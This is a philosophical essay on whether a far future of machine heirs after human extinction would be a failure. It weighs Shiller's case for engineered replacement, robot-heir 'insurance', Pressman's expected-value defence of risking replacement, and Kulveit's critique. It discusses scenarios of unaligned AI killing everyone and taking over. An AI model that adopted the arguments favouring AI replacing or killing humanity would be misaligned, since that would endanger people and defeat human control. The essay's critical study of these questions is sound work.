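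Suppose the future has a 50% chance of being worth 100 and a 50% chance of being worth nothing if humans stay in charge, but will certainly be worth 60 if machines take over. Handing control to machines raises the expected value from 50 to 60 but lowers the best attainable outcome from 100 to 60. Whether this is an improvement or a loss depends on which of the two we measure. A historian looking back would know that the machines had reached 60, but not whether humans would have reached 100.

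### The aims of the dead and the things they leave

We sometimes treat the aims of the dead as binding even on strangers. Courts, for example, enforce the wills of people the judge never met. If everyone who judges the future should give weight to what earlier people were trying to do, a future that defeated those aims would be a failure in general, not only for the people who held them.

The dead wanted incompatible things, since some of them died to spread an empire and others died to bring it down. Any future that lasts a million years will also defeat most of the aims that people have today, whether or not humans are still around. Anyone who accepts this standard must therefore treat some aims as more important than others. The last humans' wishes about what should follow them are a reasonable choice because, like a will, they concern what happens after the people who made them are gone.

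The machines' success would fulfil the last humans' wishes if those humans had raised the machines to take their place, but almost certainly not if the machines had murdered them. By the standard of defeat, under which a future fails if it defeats such wishes, only the second future would fail, even if the two worlds were exactly alike after the last human died.

By the standard of loss, a future fails if something irreplaceable is lost, whatever anyone wished for. The end of humanity meets this standard, because nobody else is quite like humans. But every century loses something irreplaceable, and we don't consider every century a failure. Jane Austen died in 1817 and nobody has replaced her, yet her death did not make the nineteenth century a failure. The standard therefore has to require a very great loss, and we would need an argument that the end of humanity is that great, which is already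 in dispute under premise 4.

How we judge the past can help here. To decide whether ancient Egypt was a failure, we would ask how well Egyptians lived, and perhaps whether they threw away easy chances to live much better. We would care less about whether they achieved half of what was possible, or whether the pharaohs' plans for eternity worked. A similar standard for the far future would require good lives on the whole and no gross, easily avoidable waste. The future with the musicians and their slaves would fail this standard, but a future of flourishing machines could meet it.

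This seems to be the best standard for a defender of the million-year verdict, but it changes the argument. Premise 5 is about futures in which valuable patterns continue. The new standard requires only that lives go well, so unrelated aliens could meet it without inheriting any of our patterns.

### How humanity ended

The machines' civilisation could outlast humanity in several ways. In one, people gradually stop having children by choice, and the machines look after the last generation. In another, an asteroid impact makes the air unbreathable, which kills people but leaves the machines running. In a third, the machines kill everyone. All three are what Torres calls terminal extinction, meaning that our species is gone for good.

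If people freely choose to have no children, nobody is wronged, though humanity may end without anyone having chosen that result, since each couple decides only about its own family. If an asteroid kills everyone, billions of people are terribly harmed, but nobody has done wrong unless someone neglected to watch the sky. If machines kill everyone, the victims lose just as much as they would to an asteroid, but they are also murdered, which is wrong even if what follows is splendid.

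The machines alive in the year one million took no part in the killing. Many countries stand on land that earlier settlers took by massacre. The massacres were crimes, but they don't make the lives of the children growing up there now worth any less. We can think the same about these machines. One difference is that the descendants of a massacre's survivors can ask for land or an apology, while the dead humans have no heirs except the descendants of their killers.

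The killing is also evidence about what the future will be like, since beings who would kill everyone for a planet may treat each other no better. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that even a superintelligent AI that destroyed humanity would incorporate much of what humans have been and done, and they compare it to Cain, who killed his brother but had both good and bad descendants. Alexandre Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, is more doubtful. He says that in the usual scenarios such a system is an unconscious tool that pursues a goal in a way nobody anticipated, for instance by giving everyone cancer to find a cure sooner. There is little reason to expect such a tool to have the qualities we want in our heirs. His reply is convincing about unconscious tools, but it does not show that every machine capable of killing us would be one.

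Even if the machines' world is not a failure, that does not make it permissible to bring it about. Whether an act is permissible depends on people's rights and on what else the agent could have done, and a future can avoid failure while being much worse than others that were available. Similarly, MacAskill says of his own work that he cares about good outcomes but does not claim that we should always maximise the good by any means.

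A tolerable result does not excuse anyone either. A man may exist only because a war drove his grandparents to the same town. He can be glad to be alive, and believe that his life is going well, without thinking any better of the people who started the war. His happiness does not excuse them, though they might have an excuse if someone had forced them or if they could not have known what they were doing.

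### Choosing to be replaced

Derek Shiller argues for bringing such a future about. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* starts from the principle that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a significantly better world if doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice from us. If we could create artificial beings with whatever traits we chose, we could give them better lives than human beings have, so Shiller thinks we should engineer our own extinction and let them replace us. This need not involve killing anyone, since people could stop having children.

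The argument is much harder to defend than the claim that a future without humans is not a failure. It works only if this future would be significantly better than one with humans and getting there would do little harm. If Scheffler is even partly right about the infertile world, the last generations could be much worse off, although raising worthy heirs might give them some of the purpose they would otherwise lose.

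Shiller's argument also depends on humans and machines competing for resources. If humans kept one thousandth of what the machines could use, our extinction would increase the machines' resources by only about 0.1%. It would be hard to show that this gain was worth ending humanity for, especially if humans were living well on their share.

It is also unclear where the replacements should stop. If the machines could build something significantly better than themselves, they would have the same reason to make way for it, and so would whatever came next. Each handover could go wrong. If each had an independent 90% chance of success, the chance of ten successes in a row would be about 35% (0.9¹⁰). Shiller could reply that the replacements should stop when the risk outweighs the likely gain, but the same test applies to the first handover, from humans to machines, and the risk may outweigh the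 gain there too.

Lavazza and Vilaça report a similar dispute between the philosophers Timothy Murphy and Richard Kraut. Kraut thinks we should perpetuate humanity because human life offers great benefits. Murphy objects that this could justify ending humanity as soon as descendants who had moved away from human nature could enjoy greater ones. Shiller's argument is therefore hard to reject for someone who wants humanity to continue only because of the benefits. People who also have partial reasons to care about humanity, or who think it has final value, have a reason to keep it going that they can weigh against the machines' better lives.

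People can want good successors without wanting to be replaced. *Why I am not a successionist* rejects the idea that we should choose an AI successor because it would be better than us, but agrees that we should try to build a worthy one if human extinction were nearly inevitable.

### Heirs as insurance

Lavazza and Vilaça offer a detailed version of this second position. They think that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should try to prevent our extinction. But if runaway climate change or incurable viruses made our extinction unavoidable, they propose that we build humanoid robots to carry on the best of what we are.

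They take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot to learn to imitate her sick daughter so that it can take the girl's place if she dies. A robot might similarly observe a person's voice, tastes and affections, and store many of their memories. Other robots could be based on average human psychology rather than on a particular person. The plan would work only if the disaster arrived slowly or we kept some robots ready in advance.

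There would probably not be enough robots for everyone, so somebody would have to decide whom to copy. Lavazza and Vilaça consider writers, who can express many feelings, and old people, who have had more experiences. They also wonder whether a society of kind and submissive Klaras would do well. Since an assembly would be unlikely to agree, they suggest leaving the choice to a machine-learning system, which might be less biased than people. But people would have to train the system, and they would already be making much of the choice when they picked the general characteristics to train it on. Lavazza and Vilaça mention characteristics such as non-violence and prosocial attitudes.

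They think the robots probably would not be conscious in the way we are, and accept that such heirs would preserve only part of the value of a world with conscious humans. Still, the robots might act well towards each other, and their knowledge could benefit any aliens who arrived later. The robots might also serve less as heirs than as a way to restore life, by restarting it from chemicals and eventually bringing back beings like us.

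Erler calls the plan an insurance policy, but worries that the money and effort might do more good if they went toward preventing extinction. He also doubts that the plan would preserve much of value. He thinks few of us would want extra years as a sort of sleepwalker, unaware of anything we did, even if we became superb pianists or finished a novel that nobody would ever consciously read. A world run by unconscious machines other than us seems no more valuable to him. He thinks the case would be much stronger for conscious heirs. If we could become those heirs ourselves, humanity would end in a "benign" way, because individuals would survive even though the species disappeared.

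His two objections are connected. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose humanity's future is worth 100 and the chance of extinction is 10%. We can afford either to build heirs who would certainly outlive us or to reduce the chance of extinction to 9%.

| What we buy | Calculation | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Less risk of extinction | 1% × 100 | 1 |
| Conscious heirs who preserve half the value | 10% × 50 | 5 |
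| Unconscious heirs who preserve 5% of it | 10% × 5 | 0.5 |
| Unconscious heirs with no value of their own but a 20% chance of restoring all of ours | 10% × 20 | 2 |

With these numbers, heirs are the better investment if they preserve more than a tenth of the value. Erler's sleepwalkers might preserve less, so his doubts about consciousness strengthen his complaint about the cost. The hope of restoring conscious life could justify the plan, but Lavazza and Vilaça imagine a planet that has become uninhabitable for carbon-based life. The robots would have to repair it or wait for it to recover before people could live there again.

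Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, reply that we can both try to prevent extinction and prepare for it. They still consider human extinction the worst case and do not want anyone to create heirs to hasten it. They also suggest making the heirs partly biological by connecting digital devices to small lab-grown models of the brain, which might make consciousness more likely.

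This answers the charge that they accept extinction too readily, but it leaves the familiar problem that people with insurance may take less care. A government that knew robots would carry on after us might spend a little less on stopping the next pandemic, even if nobody in it wanted humanity to end.

The philosopher Walter Glannon also asked whether any value could emerge from creating successors, and whether machines designed to choose correctly would lack our "freedom to fall". In a separate reply, Lavazza and Vilaça answer that the heirs would need some freedom to cope with an environment we cannot predict. The heirs might start without some of our selfishness and still build a bad society. Creating them therefore offers a chance of a good future, but we cannot know when we build them whether their world will be a failure.

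Lavazza and Vilaça also agree with Glannon that machine learning could not guarantee better heirs, because we would be relying on human concepts of what is better. They add that those concepts would not apply to heirs who were totally different from us. That seems too strong, since agony would be bad for a being however little else it had in common with us. But if it were true, we could call the heirs' world neither a failure nor a success. Lavazza and Vilaça hope instead that human value will last in forms that we cannot now imagine but could still compare with our own.

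## Judging patterns we do not know

Premise 6 is that we may believe a future is not a failure even though we do not know its patterns. A woman whose brother emigrated forty years ago and never wrote home is in a similar position. If a friend tells her that his life went well, or that it went badly, she can ask how the friend knows. We know less about the year one million than she knows about her brother, since she at least knows what kind of being he is.

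### Three meanings of "unknown"

Some things about the future may not be settled yet. If nothing in the world today fixes whether our heirs will keep slaves, nobody could know the answer now, however clever they were. We could only say how likely it is, and people could still change the odds.

Other things are settled but unforeseen. Halfway through a detective novel, you may not know who did it, but the author has already decided. In the million-year case, we suppose that a particular future comes about, so its patterns are settled within the case even though we don't know what they are. A verdict on that future is already right or wrong, and clues could make it more or less likely to be right.

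We might also be unable to understand the patterns even if someone showed them to us, just as a dog cannot learn what tax is, however often it watches its owner fill in a tax return.

Soares, who wants our descendants to astonish him, thinks people exaggerate this last possibility out of modesty. He expects that he could work out the broad outline of the far future if somebody showed it to him, though he would need a lot of help to see why a particular pastime was fun. He thinks we are better placed than an ancient Roman because we know much more about the universe and what people might build in it. We are better placed to understand the technology, but someone who knew exactly what the heirs' computers were made of might still have no idea whether the minds running on them were happy.

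We might be able to tell whether beings are doing well without understanding what they do. A dog knows nothing about tax, but it often knows that its owner is miserable, because dogs and people have lived together for thousands of years and show misery in some of the same ways. With very different minds we would have no such signs. *Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?* raises this problem (a wireheader gets pleasure by stimulating the brain's reward system directly). We could not trust such beings' answers to our questions, and we would find no familiar brain chemicals in them. If we called a being happy whenever it got what its reward system made it seek, we would also have to call a paperclip machine happy when it makes paperclips, and an electrical switch with positions labelled "pleasure" and "pain" happy when it is set to "pleasure". The essay's response is to value other beings'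 experiences only so far as they resemble human ones.

A reader replied by imagining a species without humour. If someone invented it, members who followed the writer's rule would dismiss it, and the reader thought this would be a mistake. The writer answered that they would just have different values, and that a world in which humour wasn't valuable seems acceptable. The reader then asked about aliens who feel nothing like pain and therefore see nothing bad in the torture of human beings. These aliens do seem to be making a mistake, because they don't know what torture is like for the victim. And if an experience can be bad even though the aliens can't recognise it, there can presumably be good experiences that we can't recognise.

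A lack of resemblance to us is therefore weak evidence that a life is going badly, but it also removes our usual evidence that a life is going well. The reader was confident that rats enjoy stimulation of their brains' reward areas because they try to get more of it and their brains respond much as a happy person's would. For heirs without brains like ours, we would have only behaviour as evidence, which is not enough because a paperclip machine also tries to get more of what it seeks.

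### What follows from not knowing

We could fail to recognise anything of value in the million-year future even if it contained something valuable, just as someone who can't read Finnish can't tell whether a Finnish book has a plot. So people who dread that future can't infer from this failure that it is worthless. A defender may reply that we have no right to judge beings so far beyond us, but then the defender can't conclude that their future has not failed, because that is also a judgement.

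Many defenders of strange futures move from "you can't call it a failure" to "it isn't a failure". A person can accept the first claim and suspend judgement on the second. Premise 6 depends on the second, so a defender has to support it with more than our ignorance.

Calling the chances fifty-fifty doesn't help, because the result of an even split depends on how we list the possibilities, and we don't know enough to prefer one list over another. If the possibilities are success and failure, success has a chance of one half. If they are good lives, bad lives and no lives at all, good lives have a chance of one third. If we then divide good lives into those of altered humans, conscious machines and mixtures of the two, good lives make up three of the five possibilities, and their chance rises to 60%.

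### How the year 1500 would see us

Pressman, who wants our descendants to think of us as their ancestors, points out how strange and offensive our society would seem to people in 1500. The empty churches and swimwear of a modern city would shock a devout farmer's widow from that year, and she could not follow what most people there do all day. Yet few of us think the future of 1500 has failed, so a future can shock and baffle us without being a failure.

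The obvious objection is that we judge our century by our own values, as the widow judges it by hers. Under *Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?*, the same reader described two First World War soldiers who reason in a similar way. The German thinks a German victory would be good because Germany is his country, and the man in the opposite trench reasons the same way to the opposite conclusion. They cannot both be right, so their way of reasoning is not a reliable guide to which victory would be good.

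Most societies would pass a test they set themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the inhabitants approve of their world in 95% of good futures and 90% of bad ones. If we start with even odds that a future is good, learning that its inhabitants approve raises the chance to only about 51%, since 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

The comparison with 1500 is more persuasive where the widow shares our standard. In her time about half of all children died before they were fifteen, and today fewer than one in twenty do. She would see this as an enormous improvement without having to adopt modern values. But she might also be horrified that a few people can now destroy a city in an afternoon, and we could not attribute her horror to a narrow upbringing.

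This is also only one case, and it covers just five centuries, in which people kept the same sort of bodies and feelings. A million years is two thousand times as long. The sample is also biased, because people can look back on a future only if they survive in it, so it leaves out every future in which humanity died out.

### Chains of approval

Perhaps we can trust how the changes came about. In the first test future, each generation alters its biology a little, and we can suppose that each is pleased with the result. Soares finds this kind of change attractive, and points out that children's values have always astonished their parents. If every generation welcomed the change it made, it may seem that we should welcome the final result.

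Likeness can fade away over a long series of changes, even if each stage closely resembles the one before. Approval can fade in the same way. A man might not mind moving one street further from his mother. If he keeps doing this and never minds the extra street, he can end up in another country, which he would never have agreed to at the start.

People can approve of every change they make and still make no progress. Suppose that people who live in small families feel lonely, so they form large clans. Their grandchildren find the clan elders tyrannical and set up communes. Later generations get tired of having no privacy and go back to small families. Everyone who made a change approved of it. But unless circumstances had changed, these steps cannot all have been improvements, because the last one brought people back to the arrangement they started with.

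The people who approve of a change may also not be the ones who suffer from it. If a society creates a class of obedient servants and never asks them what they think, everyone else's approval is poor evidence that the change was good.

Mistakes matter less if people can correct them. Suppose each generation in a decent society has a 1% chance of taking a disastrous turn, and each generation in a bad society has a 20% chance of recovering. In the long run, society will be decent about 95% of the time, since 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01) ≈ 0.95. If the chance of recovery is only 0.1%, society will be decent about 9% of the time, even though disastrous turns are no more likely. If some mistakes are permanent, the chance that society is still decent shrinks towards zero over time.

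These numbers are also invented, but they suggest what to look for. Learning that our heirs had kept the ability to notice misery and do something about it would give us better reason for confidence than learning that every generation had been pleased with itself. The worst mistakes would destroy this ability. If our heirs gradually stopped being conscious, nobody would be left to notice the loss, and Yudkowsky's fear that a future could lose one crucial value and never recover it would have come true.

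We could also use approval to compare the two ends of the chain directly. Soares borrows Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had become the people they wished to be. We could ask whether people today, improved in these ways, would welcome the year one million. This is a better test than asking whether the second-to-last generation would have welcomed it, but it is incomplete. Improving people is itself a series of changes, and a long enough series might turn us into people who would approve of anything.

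Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who opposes handing the future to machines, would leave any such decision to a much wiser humanity. He thinks a handover they chose after reflection would be very different from one that competition forced on us. A reader objected that you can say of anything that future humans might want it. This is a fair objection to guesses about what they would want. But if wiser people had actually met the heirs, thought hard about them and welcomed them, we would have some reason to trust their judgement, as a patient can trust a second doctor without being able to read the scan. In the million-year case, we know that the last humans died peacefully but not what they thought of their heirs.

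### What different minds tend to want

We might be able to predict how our heirs would use the world from what we know about how minds arise, just as someone who knows about dogs can predict that a puppy she has never met will want company.

Soares's rough odds of a pretty good future are predictions of this kind. He gives 85% under humans without superintelligent AI, 46% under random aliens, and about 0% under machines that humans failed to align. He bases these odds partly on why humans care for strangers. Our ancestors depended on people outside their families, could not calculate exactly which kind acts would benefit them, and grew powerful before evolution could remove the kindness that didn't. Aliens with a similar history might also care about strangers. By contrast, Soares doubts that an AI will become kind as a by-product of training on tasks that developers hope will make it clever.

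He also combines these odds into an estimate for a future whose rulers he cannot identify. If humans never build superintelligent AI, he thinks there is a 20% chance that they will keep control of their part of the universe, a 50% chance that aliens will take over, and a 30% chance that an AI that aliens built and failed to align will take over. The chance of a pretty good future is then 0.20 × 85% + 0.50 × 46% + 0.30 × 0%, or 40%. Although nobody could say how anyone in this future would spend their time, someone who disagrees with the estimate can say which number they would change.

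Pressman made a similar calculation about machine successors and got a much more hopeful result. He listed features that would make their future recognisably worth having, and multiplied together the chances of each.

| Feature of machine successors | Pressman's estimate |
|---|---|
| They are conscious | 80% |
| There is more than one of them | 90% |
| They care about each other, if they want to have fun | 99% |
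| They get bored | 90% |
| They do not just tamper with their own rewards | 80% |
| They keep learning | 90% |
| All of these together | 46% |

Because the list leaves things out, he lowered the total to about one in three. He then multiplied the chances of each feature being absent and got a chance of about four in ten million that nothing of value remains. This second figure is badly misleading because it gives the chance that all six features are missing at once, if they are independent, but a future can be worthless because it lacks only one. His own figures give a 20% chance that the successors are not conscious, and many people would consider a future without consciousness worthless.

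Pressman and Soares disagree most sharply about consciousness. Soares is about 90% confident that if people produced hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than 1% of them would be conscious. They disagree partly because they have different machines in mind, since Pressman expects successors to develop from systems that learned from human culture. Even so, both have thought about the question for years and still disagree this much, so others should not be very confident in either estimate.

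One encouraging clue in the million-year case is that the last humans die peacefully, whereas the unaligned machines Soares fears would kill everyone. Suppose the heirs are equally likely at the outset to be caring or worthless, and that humans would have had a peaceful end in 80% of the caring cases and 10% of the worthless ones. The peaceful end then raises the chance that the heirs are caring to about 89%. It counts as evidence only if the heirs were powerful enough at the time to have killed us. Even then, it is evidence about what they were like when the last human died, and they may have had hundreds of thousands of years to change.

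### An average and a verdict

Suppose that, after gathering all the evidence we can, we conclude that the unknown patterns have a 50% chance of being worth 70% of the best possible future and are otherwise worthless. Their expected value is 0.5 × 70%, or 35% of the best possible future. If a future fails whenever it achieves less than 30% of the best, this expected value is above the threshold, but there is still a 50% chance that the future fails.

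A verdict of "not a failure" should depend on the chance that the future clears the bar, rather than on its average value, because the actual future will be worth either 70% or nothing. A plank that is equally likely to be seven metres long or missing has an average length of three and a half metres, but nobody should conclude that it reaches across a three-metre stream.

The two rules can also disagree in the other direction. A future with a 95% chance of being worth 31% and a 5% chance of being worth nothing has an expected share of just under 29.5%, which is below the bar. Yet we could reasonably believe it will clear the bar.

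Expected shares matter when we have to choose what to do. A charity that funds a thousand risky projects should care about the average, because the successes can make up for the failures. Someone deciding whether to believe that a particular project succeeded should care how likely that is. We cannot say exactly how likely success must be to justify that belief, but 50% is too low, because failure is then just as likely.

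The answer also depends on which of the five standards for judging failure we use. The least demanding requires only that the future contain something of value, and we might be 90% sure that the year one million will meet it. A more demanding one requires that our heirs not have lost most of the value they could have had, and we might be only 10% sure of that. We could then believe, on the same evidence, that the future meets the first standard and fails the second.

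### Pressman's two buttons

Pressman uses expected value to defend accepting the risk that machines replace us. He imagines a choice between two buttons. The first stands for a thirty-year pause in AI development and carries a 15% chance of a nuclear war that kills about 95% of people and ends industrial civilisation. Without easily accessible fossil fuels, the survivors never rebuild, and a small population lives on Earth for some tens of thousands of years before dying out. The second button stands for going ahead with AI and carries a 10% chance that machines kill everyone, settle the universe, and create a future worth 70% of what ours would have been.

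If we give the future without a disaster a value of 1, the sums are simple.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Button one | 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × almost 0 | About 0.85 |
| Button two, with valuable heirs | 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Button two, with worthless heirs | 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 | 0.90 |

Pressman would press button two if the heirs were a recognisable species and button one if they were paperclip makers. He agrees that killer robots wiping us out would be terrible, but argues that it matters a great deal who comes next.

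His figures support the first choice but not the second. Even if the heirs are worthless, button two has the higher expected share, because it is less likely to end in disaster. It also does better if we care only about people alive today, because button one would kill 14.25% of them on average (15% × 95%) and button two would kill 10%.

He may be comparing only the worst outcomes, which would explain both choices. A small human population is better than a universe of paperclips, and he thinks a thriving machine civilisation is better still. But anyone who compared options this way would prefer button one to worthless heirs even if button one had a 99% chance of collapse, which is absurd.

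A better defence is that a ruined humanity would leave the universe free for someone else, whereas paperclip makers would use it up. Suppose that after a collapse, aliens would achieve a share *a* of the value that we could have created. Button one is then worth 0.85 + 0.15*a*, which is more than 0.90 if *a* is above one third. Pressman's switch would make sense for someone who expects that much from aliens, but he does not give this reason. He could instead say that a universe of paperclips is worse than an empty one. To justify the switch on that ground alone, a paperclip universe would have to be worth less than −0.5, making it more than half as bad as the best future is good. This is hard to believe if the paperclip makers feel nothing.

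The switch would also make sense if the two risks were reversed. With a 10% chance of collapse and a 15% chance of replacement, button one is worth 0.90. Button two is worth 0.955 with valuable heirs and 0.85 with worthless ones, so the choice would depend on how valuable the heirs were. On Pressman's figures, the choice does not depend on this unless the heirs are much worse than nothing or someone else would make good use of the universe. Most of the argument is then about whether war during a pause is really more likely than AI killing us.

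His argument also doesn't help us judge whether an unknown future has failed. A 90% chance of avoiding replacement makes button two look good, but in the million-year case humanity is already gone, so we can only judge the value of its heirs.

### A comforting belief

Kulveit thinks many people accept replacement by machines because the belief relieves distress. Some people who build AI know the arguments that it could end humanity, but want to think of themselves as good. Others are sad that machines may soon do everything they are proud of, or are frightened of extinction. A story in which the machines are our worthy heirs relieves these discomforts and makes the builders heroes. Nobody has to invent the story on purpose. People combine ideas already in circulation, such as that humans are cruel or that history has a direction, and the combinations that make people feel better tend to spread.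 Kulveit believes the story is false and dangerous, but says his explanation of why it spreads does not depend on that.

Several readers were unconvinced. One thought that most people who welcome machine successors had never felt the distress. Another pointed out that you could explain almost any belief this way, including Kulveit's own. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that some people who fear AI enjoy the feeling of knowing a momentous secret.

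Kulveit answered that he was not offering a theory of all beliefs. The idea that you should stop at a red light spreads because it is useful. But belief in succession doesn't help anyone predict or build anything, and questions about value are so difficult that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position. He added that almost no philosophers endorse the views he had in mind. At least one, Shiller, comes close to endorsing them, arguing that we should engineer our own extinction.

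A comforting belief can be true. A nervous passenger may believe that flying is safe because he could not bear to board the plane otherwise, and he is right. But if he would have believed it whatever the accident rate was, his confidence is not evidence that flying is safe. In the same way, if Kulveit is right, the number of people in Silicon Valley who expect worthy heirs is not evidence that our heirs will be worthy. Their motive for believing it does not make their arguments any better or worse.

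His explanation is more worrying for premise 6 than for most beliefs, because we will never get evidence from the year one million. The passenger's airline has to publish its accidents, but a person who has made up a pleasant picture of the far future can keep it all their life without being corrected. The same is true of someone who finds it comforting to think that nothing could ever replace us.

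Kulveit also complains that believers in succession, when challenged, defend only the modest claim that some kind of succession might be good one day, then return to the bolder claim that the successors we are likely to get will be good. The million-year verdict is a modest claim, and a person could be right about it but wrong to feel relaxed about the next thirty years.

Anyone relieved by the verdict that the future has not failed can ask what they would have to learn about humanity's heirs to change their mind. Most people would change their minds if they learned that nobody in the year one million was conscious, or that a few of the heirs kept the rest in misery. Someone who would still believe the verdict after learning this is not basing it on evidence about the heirs.
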